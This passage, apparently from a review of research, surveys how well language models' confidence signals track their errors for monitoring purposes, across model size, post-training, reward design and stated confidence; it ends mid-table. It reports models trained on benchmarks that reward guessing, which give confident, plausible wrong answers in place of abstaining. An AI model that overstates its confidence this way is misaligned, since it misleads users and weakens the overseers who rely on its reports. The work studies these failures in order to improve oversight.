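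That result is direct evidence of a token-probability signal getting worse with scale. The larger models' output was more varied because they had more right answers to give, and the same should happen wherever a question allows many good replies. This cause differs from the hidden computation that Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed in *DRIFT*.

### Why pretraining should produce calibrated probabilities

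Pretraining lowers the model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Miscalibration raises this loss. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60%, and scaling up the probabilities of the other answers so that the total stays at 100%, would reduce the average loss by about 0.02 per question.

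Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) build a theory on this observation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They prove that a model's confidence in its answers is calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment the model can easily learn. This assumption has only partial theoretical support, but it is modest because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor of text.

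The theory also predicts that calibration should fail when a model works through a problem step by step before answering. To make an answer less likely, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it must already be able to estimate how likely it is to end up with that answer. This is feasible when the answer is "Paris", however the model phrases it, but much harder when the answer depends on steps the model has not yet written.

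Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on four sets of questions, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any format, because of post-training. The researchers measured confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning, so their result applies to the meaning of an answer. The probability of any one wording can still be far lower than the chance that the answer is correct.

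Even in a pretrained model, low loss on the training text does not guarantee that confidence is reliable enough for monitoring. The loss is an average over all the text, so the model can be overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another. The training objective also doesn't ensure that confidence falls as fast as accuracy on unfamiliar input. Huang and colleagues created unfamiliar inputs by making changes that should not matter, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices, and the model's accuracy dropped.

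The training text also contains false statements. If a sentence ends with a popular misconception in 70% of the documents where it appears, a model that gives that ending a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated to its training data. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what humans say. Their large models were still well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as long as the prompt included the answer options.

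### The early evidence that larger models do better

In image recognition, researchers had found that larger networks were less well calibrated than smaller ones. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found the reverse for T5, a family of language models with up to 11 billion parameters. The larger models were usually more accurate and better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that language-model training was not limited by the amount of data in the way that image training had been, so the extra capacity went into fitting the distribution of text.

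The gains in calibration that Kadavath and colleagues reported two years later depended on the format of the questions. Their models saw lettered options and replied with a letter, so the probability of an answer was not split among different wordings of it. Calibration was worse when a model had to write out its chosen option in full, and when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. Across the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration. This makes it less likely that calibration improved with size only because accuracy did.

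For open questions, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" has the model judge whether its own proposed answer is true or false. The probability the model gives to "true" is called P(True). Because the verdict is a single token, P(True) avoids the problem of probability being split among different phrasings of the same answer.

Models found it harder to judge their own answers than options written by people, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are plausible enough for it to generate. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay near 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short questions, but less on programming and mathematics.

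The researchers also had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the judging. Larger models were better judges, even when each model judged only its own answers. In these tests, **larger models' answers were harder to check, but the models' ability to check them improved faster**. Monitoring would therefore get worse if an operator upgraded the model that answers but kept a small model as the judge, and would improve if the new model judged its own answers.

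### P(True) on newer models

Later results do not show P(True) improving steadily with size. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) tested P(True), in its original 2022 wording, on three sets of reasoning questions. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.48, 0.51 and 0.39. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than right ones. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.68, 0.70 and 0.73, about as good as using the probability of the answer itself.

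Much larger models have since done worse than Qwen2.5. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, all of which reason in writing before they answer. The questions covered general knowledge, graduate-level subjects and olympiad mathematics. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.57. The average log-probability of the tokens, which doesn't require a second pass through the model, reached 0.67.

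These models had different post-training from those of 2022 and were tested on different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. It does show that the early trend is a poor basis for prediction, because P(True) can be close to useless at around 30 billion parameters, a size between those of the two largest models Kadavath and colleagues tested.

### Ranking within one model family

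Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of five sizes the same 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Each model wrote a short line of reasoning before choosing a letter, and the researchers scored the probability of the whole text. The table shows the AUROC of each score.

| Qwen3 parameters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
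|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sequence probability | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Same, length-normalised | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Most of the rise occurs between the two smallest models. If a fifth of a model's answers are wrong, the 95% margin on each figure is about ±0.04, so the differences among the four larger models could easily be due to chance. The signal is weak at every size, but it doesn't decline over a fifty-fold increase in parameters.

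Maximum probability did no better, with an AUROC of 0.57 for the smallest model and exactly 0.50 for the next three. A score that is the same for every answer gives an AUROC of exactly 0.50, so the most likely explanation is that the maximum was practically 100% for all of these models' answers.

The kind of question made a larger difference than the size of the model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, perplexity scored 0.77 on school mathematics but only 0.54 on multiple-choice algebra questions. The algebra figure is based on only 254 questions and could be off by nearly 0.1, but the gap is much larger than that. In the baseline setting of *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the sequence probability of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.80. This is well above anything in the Qwen3 table, although Llama 3.1 8B is no larger than the fourth model in that table.

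Other families show no consistent direction:

- **Gemma and Falcon.** *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) found that its probability-based score worked better on Gemma 2B than on Gemma 7B, while for Falcon the larger model did better. The paper suggests that stronger models may make fewer but subtler errors, which would lower AUROC, though the Falcon result doesn't fit that pattern.
- **Gemma 3.** *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) tested the family from 1 to 27 billion parameters on trivia questions and found no steady trend. Uncertainty in the model's choice of output was the better predictor of errors at 1 billion parameters. At 12 and 27 billion, ambiguity in the question predicted them better.
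- **Models that also read images.** In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 depending on the method. Model family, size and generation had little effect. Stronger models could answer far more questions at a given confidence threshold, mainly because they were more accurate to begin with.

The Gemma 3 result suggests that the kinds of errors that remain change as models grow. If a larger model fails mostly on unclear questions, rather than on facts it lacks, a monitor tuned to uncertainty about facts will miss more of its failures. The paper's figures vary too much to establish this as a general rule.

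### Models with around 70 billion parameters

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) measured maximum probability in nine instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used five sets of 10,000 four-option questions and summarised the results as the area under the curve of error rate against coverage (lower is better).

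On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the area for Qwen2.5 fell from 0.165 at 7 billion parameters to 0.111 at 14 billion and 0.073 at 72 billion. The Llama and DeepSeek families improved with size on all five sets. These improvements help an operator, but higher accuracy alone could explain them.

Two of the Qwen2.5 results show the opposite trend. From 14 to 72 billion parameters, the area rose from 0.031 to 0.046 on a commonsense test and from 0.160 to 0.170 on a test of dialogue replies. The larger model was probably at least as accurate on these tests, and if so, its confidence was worse at ranking correct answers above errors.

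When Eusebi and colleagues kept only the answers that Qwen2.5-72B was most confident about, the error rate spiked on all five sets, then settled as they let in more answers. The strictest threshold could therefore give a higher error rate than a looser one. The spike is unstable because it involves few answers, but confident errors matter most when nobody checks the answers that pass.

The researchers also grouped answers by confidence and measured AUROC within each group. Outside the most confident group, it was only 0.5 to 0.6. This is partly unavoidable, because answers in the same group have similar confidence. Still, once an operator has classed an answer as "fairly confident", its maximum probability adds little information.

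### What changes when the model continues its own text

Multiple-choice tests measure a model's probabilities right after a fixed prompt. In ordinary use, a model continues text that it wrote itself, which pretraining does not train it to do. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* measures how reliable the probabilities are under these conditions in pretrained models with up to 72 billion parameters. It compares the average entropy of a model's own text with the model's average loss on human text. If the two match, the model is as uncertain as its performance on human text warrants.

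Entropy was higher than it should have been, and the gap grew as the text got longer. The researchers then fitted the gap as a power of model size. For encyclopaedia articles and stories, the exponent was about zero in the older Llama 2 and Pythia families, and about −0.13 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. At −0.13, a model a hundred times larger would have 55% of the gap. For program code, the newer families had an exponent of about −0.35, which would leave 20%.

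The improvement in calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found on lettered options carries over only weakly to free text. Calibration on free text improves as models grow, but so slowly that size alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested several token-level scores, each averaged over a complete response. The scores were better at separating questions that were easy for the model from hard ones than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. This held in all 60 combinations of model, test and score, although the difference was statistically clear in only 34. A monitor that checks one answer per question can benefit from knowing which questions are hard, but the same scores are a weaker guide for choosing the best of several attempts at one question.

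### What outsiders lose without the probabilities

A user who can't see token probabilities can try to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. This works for large differences, such as 50% against 90%, but fails at the high end, where a monitor has to separate nearly safe answers from safe ones. A model that gives an answer with 95% probability will produce it ten times out of ten in about 60% of trials, and a model that gives it with 99% probability will do so in about 90%. Ten identical replies are therefore weak evidence about which of the two models the user has.

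Repeated sampling can't recover the sequence probability of a long answer. A text of 100 tokens, each at 95%, has a probability of 0.6%, so the exact text would recur about once in 170 attempts. Token entropy needs the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose, and P(True) becomes only a "true" or "false" unless the user pays for many repeats. The user also can no longer correct the temperature. A provider could restore these methods without releasing the probability of every possible token. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* computed its scores from only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

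Response length is a simple substitute for token probabilities that works surprisingly well on reasoning tasks. Braun and colleagues counted the tokens in each response, assuming that longer responses were more likely to be wrong. This method had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 of the average log-probability. Providers that charge by the token generally report the count, so an outsider can often use it.

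However, token probabilities contain information about errors that response length doesn't. When Braun and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the token count's score fell to 0.52, because length barely varied, while the average log-probability's score fell by less than 0.02. Outsiders who can see only the token count can't use token probabilities, so for closed frontier models, only the developers can check whether the flat trend in ranking continues beyond the open models in these studies.

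## How training after pretraining changes confidence

Most people use post-trained models, and each developer post-trains differently, so a trend across released models can come from post-training rather than size. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter has to compare models that have only been pretrained, or models that went through the same post-training.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy varies widely among released models. In *PROOF* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the gap among the more accurate models ranged from 7.5 percentage points for GLM-4.7-Flash to 45 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a gap of 91 points. It gave its chosen option an average probability of 98% but was right only 7% of the time, partly because it chose "I don't know" for almost every question and the test counted that as an error. This scoring can make a cautious model look overconfident.

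### Pretrained models and their post-trained versions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early comparison of calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU and compared the probability GPT-4 gave to each lettered option with how often that option was right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained one was much less so. Average accuracy on multiple-choice exams was about the same before and after, so a change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the result. Although post-training made calibration worse, it greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

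OpenAI published this as a pair of plots, without giving a number for the error, and did not disclose the model's size. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same comparison with open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. The table shows the paper's results on MMLU.

| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained |
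|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 49% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 73% | 74% |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Among the post-trained models, the larger one is better calibrated in all three families. Before post-training, size makes little difference to calibration in two families, and the larger model is worse calibrated in the third. In every family, the large post-trained model has a higher calibration error than the small pretrained one, so someone who compared only those two might attribute the increase to size rather than post-training. For example, the error more than triples from Qwen3 4B before post-training to Qwen3 30B after it.

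Part of the larger models' advantage after post-training comes from accuracy, because an overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate. Gemma 3 4B is at this limit, with a calibration error of 0.42 and 42% of its answers wrong. In more than 650 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues also found that calibration error among overconfident models had little relation to accuracy beyond this limit. Even pretrained models with less than a billion parameters could be well calibrated on short answers, which leaves little room for larger pretrained models to do better.

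Post-training raised calibration error less in the larger models in the table. The increase was 0.05 in the larger Llama and 0.10 in the smaller, and the difference was wider in the other two families. In contrast, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports that instruction tuning reduced the entropy of a model's text and worsened its predictions of human text, and that both effects were stronger in larger models, though not in every family. Giving models of many sizes identical post-training would settle this, but nobody has done it yet.

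Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether the chat format caused the increase in calibration error. A post-trained model normally receives its input in a template that marks which text came from the user and which from the model. Without the template, post-training raised the average calibration error by 0.13. Adding the template raised it by another 0.03.

The template matters more when a model judges its own earlier answer. For the same answer, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own than when it came from the user. Having a model check its own answers worked well for the pretrained models of 2022, but this bias makes the method less reliable after post-training. An operator can partly correct this by pasting the answer into the user's turn, which lowered the calibration error of P(True) by about 0.10.

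### How a reward changes the probabilities

Suppose a question has two plausible answers and, given what the model has learned, the first has a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. A calibrated model assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the developer rewards each right answer with 1 point, a model that samples answers in those proportions earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, while a model that always gives the first answer earns an average of 0.60. Training that maximises the reward therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, although its chance of being right is still 60%.

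The pretraining loss penalises that shift. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, uses the same loss, so Nakkiran and colleagues expected it to harm calibration less than methods based on rewards or preferences. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

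Other results suggest that supervised fine-tuning can also worsen calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. On trivia questions, its calibration error was 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.20 after DPO and 0.21 after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, all worse than the pretrained model's. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may arise because they measured different things. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning, while Tan and colleagues averaged token probabilities, which also change when a model learns a more uniform style.

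A more direct test is to give a model a set of probabilities and ask it to choose at random according to them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) did this with pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models. It measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the model's choices to match the target. Instruction tuning increased this distance by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B.

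The developers of that Mistral model describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so rewards can't be the whole cause. Further training isn't harmful in itself, either. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining on trillions of extra tokens, had a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the model it started from. The pretrained models also did poorly at the task, and all of them failed when the target had five options.

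Label smoothing partly corrects the miscalibration that arises in the supervised stage, and it adds little computation. The developer trains the model to give each token of the example reply slightly less than 100% probability and to spread the rest over other tokens. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that smoothing could reduce calibration error for every combination of model and training data it tried, with little loss of accuracy.

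### Why guessing pays

Post-training also affects whether a model answers or abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to how tests score abstentions. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. This holds even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

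A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold chosen by the tester. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the threshold in the instructions for benchmarks developers already compete on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score it below a decent reply that contained fabrications.

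The mathematics is sound, but it describes a model trained to maximise its test score. Kalai and colleagues argue that competition over leaderboards leads developers to train models this way, but they did not measure how much of any model's guessing this explains. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends the argument from abstention to confidence in general, on the grounds that developers optimise what they measure and most don't measure calibration.

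A monitor can sometimes detect that a model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who saw only one reply would have had no warning, but comparing the three shows that the model was guessing, and its token probabilities would probably have shown this too. The case in the previous section is harder for a monitor, because training makes the model always give an answer that it used to give 60% of the time.

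Reducing fabrications may also require some loss of calibration. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text must make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Teaching it to reply "I don't know" takes probability away from those guesses, so its probabilities no longer match the training text.

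### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, made the worry about guessing widely known. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They estimated how hard each question was for people and classified each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

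The larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more right answers, but they avoided far fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers to many that the other models had avoided. They still failed on some questions that people find easy. People asked to check the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as right. Users therefore couldn't rely on the models to get easy questions right, or on their own judgement to catch errors on hard ones.

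The paper's title combines two causes, size and post-training. Both increased together in the GPT family, so the results for those models can't show which one reduced the non-answers. A drop in non-answers also doesn't always mean a loss of caution, because a pretrained model may fail to answer by drifting off the question. The monitors in this study were people reading the text. They missed wrong answers because those answers had become convincing, but a confidence score might still have flagged them.

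Later models show that developers can reverse the decline in abstention. When OpenAI announced the paper by Kalai and colleagues in 2025, it compared two of its small reasoning models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1%, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the older model scores 2 points higher. If each error also loses a point, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

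### Rewarding honest confidence

A threshold teaches a model when to answer, but a monitor can do more with a probability. A developer can train a model to write one by rewarding it with the Brier score. Suppose the model reports confidence $c$ in an answer whose true chance of being right is $p$. The average squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The model controls only the last term, which is zero when $c=p$, so the reward is highest when the model reports the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

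On its own, this reward could give a perfect score to a model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong and reports 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues fixed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding 1 point for a right answer. Under their method, RLCR, a model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right earns an average reward of $p^2$, so it still gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

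Wang, Luo and colleagues compared RLCR with several later methods on Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained on mathematics problems, then tested on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight of other questions. The table gives the averages. ReDoubt, a 2026 method from Bani-Harouni and colleagues, starts with a model already trained to get answers right, then trains only its confidence, not its reasoning. CalibSFT is Wang and colleagues' own method.

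| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as released | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| CalibSFT, then ReDoubt | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

Rewarding only right answers hardly changed calibration on mathematics and made it worse on other subjects. RLCR more than halved the calibration error on mathematics and improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which recalibration alone would not do. Much of the gain disappeared on other subjects. Training accuracy and confidence separately helped calibration there, but not on mathematics. DCPO, a 2026 method from Ma and colleagues that trains accuracy and confidence in the same run, was also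 better calibrated on mathematics (an error of 0.12) than on other subjects (0.32).

Wang and colleagues attribute a model's overconfidence after reinforcement learning to the confidence it reported before that training, which they call its confidence prior. They sampled ten responses per question from three models, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces, so it has little chance to teach low confidence to a model that almost never reports it.

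Training does less to correct overconfidence when a model rarely reports low confidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and can report either 30% or 95%. The average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.63 for reporting 95%. If the model makes each report half the time, training pushes it towards the 30% report with a strength of about 0.11. If it reports 30% only once in a hundred times, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, even though the difference in penalty is the same. In a model trained with RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

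CalibSFT deals with this by widening the model's range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the response is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 30% of the responses are right, each right one gets a target of 65% and each wrong one 15%, so the average target is still 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value. It learns confidence from all of these responses but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

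This first stage alone is another case where calibration improved but discrimination got worse. On subjects other than mathematics, it cut the calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to be less confident in general without learning which answers warranted lower confidence. Adding reinforcement learning brought AUROC back up. Wang and colleagues also tested CalibSFT on a smaller Gemma 4 model, where it roughly halved the calibration error left by RLCR, but they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

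### Recovering calibration from the pretrained model

Tan and colleagues use the pretrained version of a model to estimate confidence in the post-trained version's answers, leaving the post-trained model unchanged. In the simpler form of their method, BaseCal, the post-trained model writes an answer, and the pretrained model computes the probability of each token in that answer, given the question. The confidence score is the average of these probabilities. The method doesn't require answers labeled as right or wrong.

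Across five sets of questions and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the calibration error by 56% compared with the post-trained models' own probabilities. The gains persisted in larger models. The table shows the calibration error of Qwen2.5 on trivia questions.

| Qwen2.5 parameters | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model's own probabilities | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
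| Pretrained model's probabilities for the same answers | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Calibration improves with size in both rows, though higher accuracy may account for some of the improvement. The post-trained model's own probabilities are worse calibrated at 72 billion parameters than the pretrained model's are at 7 billion. For this model family and these questions, post-training affects calibration more than a tenfold difference in size does.

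Results were weaker on harder questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 0.17 to 0.03 on one set of trivia questions, but only from 0.53 to 0.30 on another set of factual questions. Temperature scaling, which fits one temperature to a sample of labelled answers, lowered the error on the second set to 0.09. But a temperature fitted to one set of questions often fails on another. When Tan and colleagues applied temperatures fitted on one dataset to another, the calibration error rose by 0.09 on average. So although Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple temperature change largely corrects the effect of reinforcement learning, the operator needs labelled answers from the kind of question the model will face.

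BaseCal's effect on ranking is less clear. Tan and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers above fixed confidence thresholds, which tends to favor a method that lowers confidence, because fewer answers pass the threshold. Their Brier scores are a fairer comparison, because when two sets of confidence scores for the same answers are both almost perfectly calibrated, the set with the lower Brier score separates right from wrong answers better. On the first set of trivia questions, Llama's Brier score was 0.170 with temperature scaling and 0.172 with BaseCal, so the pretrained model added no information about which answers were wrong. It did add information on MMLU, where the Brier score was 0.202 with temperature scaling and 0.147 with BaseCal.

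This method requires an additional pass through a second model. A version that needs less compute learns a linear map from the post-trained model's last hidden states to those of the pretrained model. It reduced the error by 50%, almost as much as the two-model version. The success of a linear map suggests that post-training preserves much of the information about confidence but changes how that information affects the output. The linear-map version needs hidden states, so it isn't output-based monitoring. The two-model version needs only the answer's text and the matching pretrained model, but developers of closed models generally don't release that model.

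### What trained confidence tracks

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to estimate their own accuracy. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model predicted the probability it would give to the right option, and a probe on the last layer read out the prediction. On topics outside the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that models without this training stated in words. Some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of text, so the training may have taught the models less than the scores suggest.

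The researchers then checked whether the trained confidence was really following accuracy. The alternative was what they call output consistency, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. With $M$ options and entropy $H$, it is

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Accuracy and consistency usually agree, because a competent model mostly concentrates its probability on right answers. They diverge when a model concentrates its probability on a wrong answer. For example, if it gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on the question is 1% and its consistency is 0.88.

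On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was near zero on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

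Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered specialties that the training had left out. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, confidence switched to following consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy. The models seem to have learned both how concentrated their answers are, which they can apply to any question, and how well they do on particular kinds of question, which they can't apply to other kinds.

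Consistency is still a useful guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. But anyone who can see the probabilities of the options can calculate consistency without any training. So on inputs far from the training data, calibration training mostly reproduces a signal the operator may already have, and it also fails on the errors a model makes with full confidence.

These models were small and answered without written reasoning, and larger ones may carry their knowledge of their own accuracy further. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle layer, it still followed consistency but lost most of its ability to follow accuracy. They suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case its internal state may be the same for both.

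## Asking the model how sure it is

A user who sees only a model's text can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. In most tests, larger models report better-calibrated confidence, mainly because they are right more often while the numbers they report hardly change. Sometimes their confidence also distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better, but this varies with the model family and the type of question.

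### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a numerical confidence rating together. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked each model for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 meant certainty and 25 meant a blind guess among four options. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, also asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and took the guess with the highest probability as the answer. They borrowed the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before they respond.

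A user can also wait for the model to answer, then ask in a second message for the probability that the answer is right. This is the written counterpart of P(True). The model writes the probability as a number, so nobody has to read the probability it assigns to the token "true".

A model can express its confidence in words instead of numbers. It picks a phrase from a list that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the monitor converts the phrase into a probability. Tian and colleagues based this conversion first on a survey of what 123 people took such phrases to mean, and then on how often the model was right when it used each phrase. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the calibration error was 0.24 with the survey's probabilities and 0.08 with the measured ones, so the model's phrases did not match the probabilities that people attach to them.

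### Why the reply is generated text

When a model states how confident it is, the software picks the number from the model's next-token distribution, as it does every other word in the reply. Suppose the model gives a 55% probability to writing "95%" and 45% to writing "60%". At temperature zero the user always sees "95%", and the text doesn't show that "60%" was almost as likely.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. This is too strong as a general claim, because in most tests a model's stated confidence carries some information about whether its answer is correct. But it fits several patterns that researchers have measured. For example, people favor round numbers, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measures the same tendency in models by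 counting confidence reports that are multiples of five.

Small models mostly report very high confidence when asked how sure they are. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven post-trained models on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the replies gave a confidence of 95% or more, although the models' accuracy was far lower. The token probabilities of an answer barely predicted the confidence stated after it.

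Cacioli then replaced the percentage with ten phrases and told the models to give no reasoning or explanation. Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, including some that had answered most questions correctly before. The request for confidence disrupted the answers themselves, which could not happen if the model had already settled on an answer and reported its certainty separately.

A model can have better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on trivia, compared with 0.70 for the entropy of the first token. Training the model on its own success rates raised the AUROC of its stated confidence to 0.77. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal signals for accuracy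 and stated confidence had nearly unrelated directions.

### The 2023 finding

Tian and colleagues made the method popular by showing that it could avoid some of the damage post-training does to token probabilities. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA. Many providers did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated an answer's probability by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed. The table gives GPT-4's calibration error.

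| How the researchers got GPT-4's confidence | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
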